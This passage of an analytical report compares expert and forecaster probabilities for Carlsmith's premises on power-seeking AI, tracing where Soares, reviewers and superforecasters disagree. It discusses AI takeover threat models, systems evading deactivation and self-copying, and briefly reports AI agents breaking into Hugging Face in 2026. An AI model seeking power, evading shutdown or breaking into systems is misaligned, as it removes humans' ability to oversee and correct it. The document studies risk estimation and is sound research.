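5. Disempowerment, 40 percent. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people might still bring the problem under control.
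6. Catastrophe, 95 percent. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, which for Carlsmith means a drastic fall in the value of the futures open to humanity.

The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

These premises divide the classical argument differently from the list at the start. The timelines and incentives premises correspond to the claim that people build superintelligence, although Carlsmith's systems need not be smarter than humanity collectively. The alignment difficulty premise covers both wrong goals and the generalization gap. The premises about high-impact failures and disempowerment cover the first critical try and society's response. Value fragility matters most to the last premise, because someone who expects slightly wrong values to produce a decent future may not consider losing power a catastrophe.

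Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10 percent, without saying in the report which premises he had changed. He had told Soares that he was thinking of raising the probability of the disempowerment premise, because a system that can do a trillion dollars of damage may often also be able to take over. Raising that probability from 40 to 80 percent would alone bring his total to just above 10 percent.

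In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares assigns the same six premises probabilities of 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent. He chose these figures quickly and rounded them to the nearest 5. They multiply to 69 percent, which he thinks is too low because some catastrophes would not fit all six premises. He also suspects that dividing the argument into so many steps made him underestimate the total.

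### Swapping one premise at a time

If Soares used Carlsmith's 40 percent for alignment difficulty instead of his own 90, his total would fall from 69 to 31 percent. If Carlsmith used Soares's 90, his total would rise from 5 to 12 percent. The swap changes Soares's total by about 38 percentage points and Carlsmith's by about 6, but both totals change by the same factor, 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25.

The ratio between the two totals is the product of six such factors:

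0.690 / 0.051 ≈ 13.4 ≈ 1.31 × 1.25 × 2.25 × 1.46 × 2.38 × 1.05

Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so each premise gets a definite share of the gap:

share of a premise = log(its factor) / log(13.4)

The factor of 2.25 for alignment difficulty is 1.17 doublings, and the overall factor of 13.4 is 3.75 doublings. Alignment difficulty therefore contributes 1.17 / 3.75, or 31 percent, of the gap.

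| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Share of the gap | Soares's total with Carlsmith's figure | Carlsmith's total with Soares's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 85% | 10% | 53% | 6.7% |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 9% | 55% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 31% | 31% | 11.6% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 95% | 15% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 33% | 29% | 12.2% |
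| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 2% | 66% | 5.4% |

No premise accounts for much more than a third of the gap, which fits Carlsmith's guess that he is more hopeful than Soares about many questions. But alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment together account for 79 percent of it. If Soares used Carlsmith's figures for the last two, his total would fall to about 20 percent. If he used Carlsmith's figures for all three, it would fall to 9 percent.

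The catastrophe premise contributes very little to the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares, because they agree almost completely that losing power to misaligned AI would ruin the future. Value fragility therefore can't explain much of their disagreement through this premise, but it could still affect the disempowerment premise by changing whether an AI system attempts a difficult takeover.

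Different expectations about when people will build such systems don't explain much either. If we assume that the systems are possible and that there are strong incentives to build them, Carlsmith's total rises to about 10 percent and Soares's to 81 percent, which is still about eight times as high.

These shares divide up a ratio of probabilities, whereas the earlier comparisons used odds. With odds, a premise's share would depend on whose list we started from. For example, swapping the figures for alignment difficulty multiplies Carlsmith's odds of catastrophe by 2.4 but divides Soares's by 5.0.

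Carlsmith also gives a version with three premises, so we can check whether the result depends on having six. He puts 65 percent on timelines, 35 percent on alignment being much harder than misalignment, and 20 percent on misaligned systems disempowering people catastrophically. Soares gives 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. In this version, the last premise accounts for 55 percent of the gap. The corresponding premises in the longer version (high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe) together account for 50 percent, so the two versions roughly agree.

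### Nanda and the other reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to assess Carlsmith's report, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers. Aschenbrenner (2021) filled in a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, with instructions to read the report first and permission to answer briefly. The figures are therefore probably quick judgements, like Soares's. The table ranks the reviewers by their stated totals and gives Soares's six-premise product.

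| Person | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
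| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no figure | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | no figure | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
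| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Half of the twelve reviewers gave a total of 2 percent or less. A group of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, later gave the same premises a total of 1 percent, according to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher, puts alignment difficulty at 70 percent, closer to Soares's 90 than to Carlsmith's 40. Yet his total is 9 percent, less than a seventh of Soares's. Most of that gap comes from other premises, because Soares's total would still be 54 percent if he used Nanda's figure for alignment difficulty.

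The incentives premise accounts for 34 percent of this gap, the largest share. Nanda saw only a 50 percent chance of strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand the value of power. High-impact failures contribute 20 percent, disempowerment 19, timelines 13, alignment difficulty 12 and catastrophe 1.

Events since then have tested Nanda's figure for incentives more than his others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 made and carried out plans, so at least one large company evidently had reason to build systems that do this. If Nanda had given incentives 95 percent, his total would have been 17 percent. In 2026 he said the chance of extinction is 10 percent or more, which is compatible with either total.

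The same calculation gives very different results for other reviewers. Each column shows how much each premise contributes to the gap between that reviewer's total and Soares's 69 percent. A negative share means the reviewer gave that premise a higher probability than Soares did.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Nanda | Wallace | Software engineer | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10% | 13% | 58% | −2% | 25% |
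| Incentives | 9% | 34% | 6% | 20% | 5% |
| Alignment difficulty | 31% | 12% | 30% | 3% | 17% |
| High-impact failures | 15% | 20% | 0% | 66% | 8% |
| Disempowerment | 33% | 19% | 6% | 2% | 32% |
| Catastrophe | 2% | 1% | no figure | 10% | 14% |

More than half of Wallace's gap comes from his belief that people probably won't be able to build such systems by 2070. The gap would shrink greatly if he came to expect them sooner, even if he learned nothing new about how dangerous they are.

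The software engineer's estimates come closest to fitting the rival explanation. This reviewer gave alignment difficulty 80 percent and disempowerment 90 percent, both near Soares's figures, but gave high-impact failures only 10 percent because they were optimistic that people would respond to warning shots and correct problems before they did so much damage. Two thirds of the gap therefore comes from a belief about how people will react.

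Aschenbrenner comes closest to rejecting value fragility. He thought AI systems that escaped correction would probably have only subtly wrong values, and might even have better values than humans, so he gave the catastrophe premise a probability of 50 percent. Accepting Soares's 100 percent would only have doubled his total, from 0.5 to 1 percent. His figures for disempowerment and timelines affect his total more.

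A weakness of using logarithms is that a premise can account for a large share of a gap without making a difference that anyone would act on. In his review, Thorstad gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1 percent. Substituting Carlsmith's 40 percent would multiply Thorstad's total by 400, but only to about 0.009 percent.

### Premises that combine several disagreements

The premises about high-impact failures and disempowerment together account for 48 percent of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates. We can't tell how much of this comes from disagreement about the first critical try and how much from disagreement about coordination, because both affect the same two premises. For example, two people could each give disempowerment a 40 percent probability for different reasons. One might expect the first systems that fail badly to be too weak to finish a takeover, so that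 people get another try. The other might expect governments to react in time and shut the systems down.

Soares's two figures of 95 percent also combine these questions. They reflect both his doubts about how society would respond to a warning shot and his belief that few failures would be small enough to serve as one. Convincing him that governments are more competent than he thinks would address only his doubts about society's response.

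Even the division between 15 percent for high-impact failures and 33 for disempowerment is partly arbitrary, because it depends on the threshold of a trillion dollars. Suppose Carlsmith had chosen a much lower threshold and thought there was a 90 percent chance of reaching it. To keep the same overall chance of disempowerment, he would have to reduce his figure for the next step from 40 to about 29 percent:

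0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26 ≈ 0.90 × 0.29

If Soares kept 95 percent for both, high-impact failures would account for only 2 percent of the gap and disempowerment for 46 percent. The split would change without anyone changing their mind about whether AI will take over, so the combined share of 48 percent is more informative than either part.

The alignment difficulty premise is also only partly technical. Carlsmith compares the difficulty of building safe systems with that of building unsafe ones that are "superficially attractive to deploy", and how attractive a system must be before developers deploy it depends on how careful they are. Soares suspects that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith comes from this phrase. He expects that companies under pressure will deploy systems with obvious faults, so his 90 percent estimate already includes reckless deployment. Carlsmith's 40 percent estimate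 accounts for public backlash, regulation and legal liability, which he expects to make doubtful systems less attractive. He also notes that researchers have about 50 years to make progress, which bears on how tractable the problem is.

Hopes about research and coordination therefore affect all three premises that make up 79 percent of the gap. Depending on how strongly these hopes influenced each figure, they could account for almost none of the gap or for nearly four fifths of it. Nanda suggested making warning shots a separate premise. That would help, but it would help more to ask each person for the probability of disempowerment twice, first assuming that no government responds and then assuming that governments respond quickly.

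Soares may not have been assessing the same systems as Carlsmith. He used his own idea of a dangerous AI system, one that can reason deeply enough to design things like microscopic machines that kill people. He warned that some of his disagreement about disempowerment could therefore appear under alignment difficulty instead.

### The multi-stage fallacy

Soares also objects to the method because it can lead to what he calls the multi-stage fallacy. People who divide an argument into many steps and try to sound reasonably uncertain about each may give every step about 50 percent. The total is then about 1.6 percent (1/64) for six steps and 12.5 percent (1/8) for three, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two. Soares's example of the fallacy is the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination.

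The same method can make survival look unlikely. Soares imagines that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it. If these conditions had probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which aren't his own figures, the chance of survival would be 22.5 percent. An estimate can therefore depend heavily on whether someone lists the requirements for catastrophe or the requirements for survival.

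Carlsmith accepts that this can happen but replies that some arguments do need many things to be true. His example is the prediction that lightning will hit you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. Anyone assessing that prediction should multiply several small probabilities. He thinks an argument should be given as many steps as it requires. He objects to the survival example because humanity might survive without all three conditions, for instance if a mediocre research community solved an easy version of the problem.

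He also concedes that his premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. Developers might deploy a system that doesn't look attractive, or alignment might be easy and people might still get it wrong. He doesn't think such cases make up as much as half of the risk. If they did, his original total would double to about 10 percent, still far below Soares's.

The more serious difficulty is that the premises may share causes. Carlsmith's figures are conditional, so his figure for disempowerment should assume that the first four premises have already come true. Soares thinks people don't adjust their later figures enough when they make this kind of assumption. If the first few steps of a detailed prediction come true, whoever made it probably understood something, and the remaining steps become more likely.

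The size of the effect can be worked out from the two lists. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Soares's figures are right and an 80 percent chance that Carlsmith's are. The correct total is the weighted average of the two totals:

0.2 × 0.690 + 0.8 × 0.051 ≈ 0.18

If this person instead averages the figures for each premise and then multiplies the averages, the result is

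0.69 × 0.84 × 0.50 × 0.71 × 0.51 × 0.96 ≈ 0.10

The second method gives 10 percent instead of 18 because it doesn't update the person's confidence in each list when the earlier premises come true. The probability that the first four premises are all true is 73 percent on Soares's list but only 14 percent on Carlsmith's. If all four came true, the person should raise their confidence in Soares's list from 20 to 57 percent. Their probability of disempowerment should then be about 72 percent, not the 51 percent that the second method uses.

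Carlsmith suggests possible shared causes: AI might advance very suddenly, society might be generally incompetent, or Yudkowsky might be right about most things. He doesn't think the ease of alignment has much to do with how soon advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. Our beliefs about these questions may still be connected, because evidence that Yudkowsky is right about one is a reason to trust him more on the others.

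The reviewers' experience suggests that the fallacy is real. Garfinkel, commenting on the collected reviews, wrote that he was surprised his premises implied only 0.4 percent. He would have expected a couple of percent, and he thought the number of steps might have lowered the result. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 percent, but he gave a total of 65 percent, partly because he too was worried about this fallacy. Soares got 77 percent from three premises and 69 percent from six.

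But the effect is too small to explain most of the gap. It lowered Garfinkel's total by a factor of perhaps five and Kokotajlo's by a factor of 1.5, whereas Soares's total is more than 13 times Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's three-premise version also gives about 5 percent, but that is only weak evidence in his favour, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent and had become used to thinking in six steps.

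Carlsmith also says he tried to allow for the fact that detailed predictions about the future are usually wrong and that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. Both adjustments probably lowered his figures, so some of his disagreement with Soares about a premise may come from a general distrust of such arguments.

### From the reviewers to Hinton and Bengio

Carlsmith and several of the reviewers are philosophers, not machine learning scientists. The two highest totals came from Soares, an AI alignment researcher, and Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Nanda and the two anonymous reviewers also work in AI or computer science, and all three gave totals below 10 percent, but for different reasons. Nanda's largest disagreement with Soares is about incentives, the software engineer's is about high-impact failures, and the computer scientist considered disempowerment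 extremely unlikely. Three people are too few to show what scientists generally believe.

We have no comparable list for Hinton or Bengio. Bengio's 2023 calculation is the nearest thing to one. Without his doubt about timing, it comes to about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), where 0.5 is the chance that humanity fails to hold off an attack. Replacing the 0.5 with Soares's 95 percent for disempowerment raises the result to 76 percent:

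0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76

This suggests that Bengio's estimate depends heavily on whether people could win. The swap is approximate, because the 0.8 is inferred and includes attacks by people using AI. The even chance he gives people of holding off an attack is ambiguous in the same way as Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. It could come from doubts about how powerful the AI would be or from confidence that people would act together against it.

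## Testing the explanations against forecasts

Bengio's estimate could rest on several different sets of reasons. Researchers can find out what an estimate depends on by asking people in advance which events would change their minds, then checking whether their estimates changed when such events happened.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

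The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. In an earlier tournament, all of them had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10 percent. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

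The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed tiny for at least a million years. A takeover that left most people alive and prosperous would not count.

| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
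| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Nobody in the study started above 65 percent, so it included no one with an estimate like Soares's. The concerned group's final median was at the top of Hinton's usual range, while the sceptics' estimates were far below those of the typical researcher in AI Impacts' surveys. The study is therefore about a different disagreement, between people roughly as worried as Hinton and people who are hardly worried about extinction this century.

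It is still useful evidence on Field's suggestion that sceptics are simply unfamiliar with the arguments. After eight weeks of discussion, both groups listed the best arguments on each side and the lists mostly matched, yet the sceptics' median had barely moved. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics summarised the concerned position, they left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Soares and Carlsmith have the same dispute, over whether to multiply the probabilities of the requirements for survival or of those for extinction.

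### Measuring what an answer would change

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, nearly all about events before the end of 2030. They turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their probability of existential catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

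They then used two measures. Value of information is how far one person should expect the answer to move their estimate. Value of discrimination is how far the answer should narrow the gap between two people. Both start from a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, p and q, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Let U be existential catastrophe and C the event in the question. The published figures fit this formula, with logarithms to base 10:

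value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, it will fall to about 15.7 percent. The value of information is

0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

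Knowing for certain whether catastrophe was coming would be worth 0.217 to her on the same scale. The question about copying and shutdown was worth about 2 percent of that, which made it one of the better questions for someone in the concerned group.

For value of discrimination, the gap between two people with estimates a and b is D(a, b) + D(b, a). The measure is the present gap minus the gap they should expect after learning the answer:

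value of discrimination = gap now − [c × gap if C + (1 − c) × gap if not C]

Here c is a compromise between their two probabilities for the event, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A negative result means learning the answer should move them further apart.

The best-performing question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. In Rosenberg and colleagues' illustration, a sceptic they call Blake gave this a 15 percent chance and a concerned participant they call Yael gave it 31.5 percent, so c is about 22 percent.

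| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Difference in points | Gap in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The value of discrimination is therefore

0.493 − (0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401) ≈ 0.026

or about 5 percent of the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues put the narrowing at 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, although averaging the differences in the table gives about 1.0. Either way, the best question would leave roughly 95 percent of this pair's disagreement in place. The expected narrowing comes entirely from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. If METR did find these abilities, the two would disagree more than they do now.

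A question could in principle remove much more of a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent and 40 percent. Both agree that catastrophe would be 90 percent likely if explosive economic growth occurred by 2030, and very unlikely if it did not. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would remove 99 percent of their disagreement. Real disputes would look like this if they depended on a single premise that people could check by 2030.

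### Would regulation or a solution to alignment close the gap?

Several questions are relevant to the rival explanation. Each figure below is the median for one group, so the figures in the same row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned / sceptics | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | narrows by 5.4% |
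| The US adopts five of twelve proposed AI policies | 36% / 50% | 18% / 0.10% | narrows by 0.05% |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | widens by 1.5% |
| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% / 15% | 17% / 0.10% | widens by 0.9% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied it carefully accept | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | widens by 2.0% |
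| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | widens by 10.3% |

Different hopes for regulation don't explain the disagreement, because the two groups still give very different estimates when they assume that the regulation has passed. The concerned group's median would then be 18 percent and the sceptics' 0.10 percent. An enforced international pause would lower the concerned group's median to 9 percent, still about a hundred times the sceptics' estimate.

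It isn't even clear which group expected more regulation. On the question that participants spent an hour on, the sceptics gave a 50 percent chance that at least five of twelve policies would be adopted, and the concerned group gave 36 percent. On a ten-minute version that required only four of the same policies, the sceptics gave 15 percent and the concerned group gave 65. The sceptics' two answers are hard to reconcile, since a government that has adopted five policies has also adopted four, so the ten-minute forecasts are evidently rough.

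A theoretical solution to alignment would make a larger difference. The concerned group originally estimated 25 percent and the sceptics 0.10 percent, so the concerned group's odds were about 333 times as high, a gap of 8.4 doublings. With such a solution, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 2 percent, which would remove about four of those doublings. The concerned group's estimates therefore depend heavily on how tractable alignment is. But both groups gave such a solution a 5 percent chance, so different expectations of finding one can't explain their disagreement.

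The median concerned participant, who was about as worried as Hinton, saw a 75 percent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. A theoretical solution by 2030 could account for at most five of those 75 points, because the group's median chance of one was only 5 percent. Without the five US policies, the group's median probability of catastrophe would be 28 percent, still far below 95 percent. Most of their hope must have come from something else, possibly doubt about the premises, work or agreements after 2030, or practical safety methods that fall short of a theoretical solution. The 2030 deadline makes this test weaker than a question about the whole century would have been.

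Of the events on the list, a year-long war between major powers would have raised the median concerned participant's estimate the most, but only to 40 percent, still far below Soares's.

Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the earlier tournament would put the risk at 5 percent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Shah and Richard Ngo) would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would not have changed their own estimate at all in response to the alignment researchers. If at least three of the researchers did halve their estimates, the gap between the groups would narrow. But that probably won't happen, and the concerned group would then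 become slightly more worried, so the expected gap grows.

Rosenberg and colleagues think people would treat such a change of mind mainly as a sign of surprising new evidence. It also means some of the gap can persist because each side learns from different people. Hinton's adjusted estimate is unusual because he says it takes account of everybody he knows.

No question did better partly because the answers arrive by 2030, while the catastrophe could happen at any time before 2100. The sceptics also couldn't consistently expect large changes in their own estimates. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can expect at most a 10 percent chance of learning something that would raise it to 1 percent, because otherwise the estimate should already be higher. And nobody asked participants how they would react if several of the events happened together.

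### A thousand years and a broader set of harms

The two groups gave much closer estimates when the question covered more time and more kinds of harm. In a separate survey, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make average well-being very low within a thousand years. Some of these outcomes involved people misusing AI. The median estimate was 40 percent in the concerned group and 30 percent among the sceptics.

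| Chance of at least one of these harms | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The rows for the separate periods don't add up to the last row because medians generally don't add.

The survey changed both the event and the period, so its results don't show that the groups disagreed only about timing. The final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20 and 0.12 percent, which are 7.7 doublings of the odds apart. Broadening the event while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces this gap to 2.7 doublings, and then extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 0.6. By this measure, most of the narrowing comes from counting milder harms. In percentage points, however, broadening the event widens the gap from 20 to 27 points, and extending the period then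 narrows it to 10.

The two groups disagreed most about the outcome the classical argument predicts, that AI would intentionally cause human extinction. The median concerned participant gave this a 12 percent chance of happening by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 0.02 percent. Yet both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by then (88 and 90 percent). They agreed far less about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

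Some sceptics expected a few important tasks to keep requiring people, and others thought that robots would lag behind. The sceptics also gave a 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, for instance because people had decided against it or because it cost too much. The concerned group gave this a 4 percent chance. The difference gives some support to the rival explanation, but the scenario covers decisions made for ordinary economic reasons as well as those made out of caution.

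The difficulty of killing everyone explains only a little of the disagreement. When participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' medians were still 32 and 1 percent.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found a difference that went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. General attitudes like these can shift someone's answer to every premise, which makes it hard to trace the disagreement to a single one.

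### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six premises

In another 2023 project, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to put probabilities on Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The last two columns below show shares of the gaps, calculated by the same method as before. A share is negative where the superforecasters gave a higher probability than Carlsmith.

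| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Soares | Share of gap with Carlsmith | Share of gap with Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% | 85% | −6% | 1% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 100% | −4% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% | 90% | −12% | 8% |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 65% | 95% | 30% | 23% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% | 95% | 65% | 51% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 100% | 27% | 16% |

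The superforecasters differ most from Carlsmith on disempowerment, by a factor of eight. They were more pessimistic than he was about building AI systems that don't seek power. But they thought that even if power-seeking systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, humanity had only a 5 percent chance of permanently losing power. A technical breakthrough in alignment would therefore matter less to them than evidence about whether people can contain a misaligned system. Their 5 percent, like Carlsmith's figure for this premise, could reflect confidence in human institutions or doubt about what AI could do.

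The superforecasters also doubt value fragility more than most people who have put figures on these premises. They gave a 40 percent chance that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this premise largely a matter of ethics and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Raising the figure to Soares's 100 percent would multiply the superforecasters' total by 2.5. Their doubt about disempowerment lowers the total much more.

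Their six figures multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their stated total was 1 percent. Asked separately, they gave a 40 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and a 6 percent chance that, if it did, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These multiply to 2.4 percent. The estimate for the longer period is again higher, although the definitions also differ.

Carlsmith became a little less confident after seeing the results. He wrote that the arguments in the reviews hadn't moved him much, that superforecasters have less of a track record on long-term questions, and that he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. If so, adjusting fully to the superforecasters would have counted their disagreement twice.

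### What has changed people's estimates

Six of the eleven concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates during the project, and none raised them. Three gave political reasons, since governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, which still counts as a catastrophe in this report. The sixth gave no reason.

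The table puts the three political changes beside two others already described. Sizes are in doublings or halvings of the odds.

| Who and when | Change | Size | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant, 2023 | 60% to 30% | 1.8 | partly that coordination and a slowdown looked more likely |
| Concerned participant, 2023 | 25% to 20% | 0.4 | important people were taking the risk more seriously |
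| Concerned participant, 2023 | 21% to 18% | 0.3 | the EU and US seemed likely to regulate |
| Dalrymple, 2026 | 40–50% to 5–8% | 2.9 to 4.2 | low risk even without further alignment research |
| Soares, 2021 to 2025 | 77% to 95% | 2.5 upwards | no reason given for a change |

The first three rows show that hopes for coordination can affect the estimates of people who are already worried, but not that coordination explained the difference between the two groups, which remained enormous after the good news. Dalrymple's change was larger than any of the three political ones and concerned the AI systems themselves, but there are too few cases to establish that technical evidence generally moves people more.

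Soares gave a higher probability in 2025 than in 2021, but he may not have changed his mind. His 2021 estimate covered the years to 2070 and allowed for the chance that humanity would change course, whereas his 2025 estimate has no end date and assumes that current trends continue. These two differences could account for the whole increase. Yudkowsky claims certainty but gives no percentage, so his view can't be tracked in the same way.

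Hinton's and Bengio's remarks are harder to use as a test. Hinton gave the same 10 to 20 percent in June 2025 and in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That range is his adjusted estimate, so his unadjusted estimate could have changed while the range stayed the same. Bengio's 2025 warning contains no probability to compare with his 2023 estimate of 20 percent. In these remarks, neither man attributes a change in an estimate to a premise, a technical method or a political event.

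The DeepMind pollster's hopes for global cooperation rose with progress in AI governance. In the same retrospective, the pollster wrote that language models seemed to pursue outcomes surprisingly little for how capable they were, and that their ability to deceive lagged a bit behind their usefulness for alignment research. Yet the pollster didn't expect the team's answers to have changed much. So someone can become more hopeful about politics while their colleagues' views of the classical argument hardly change.
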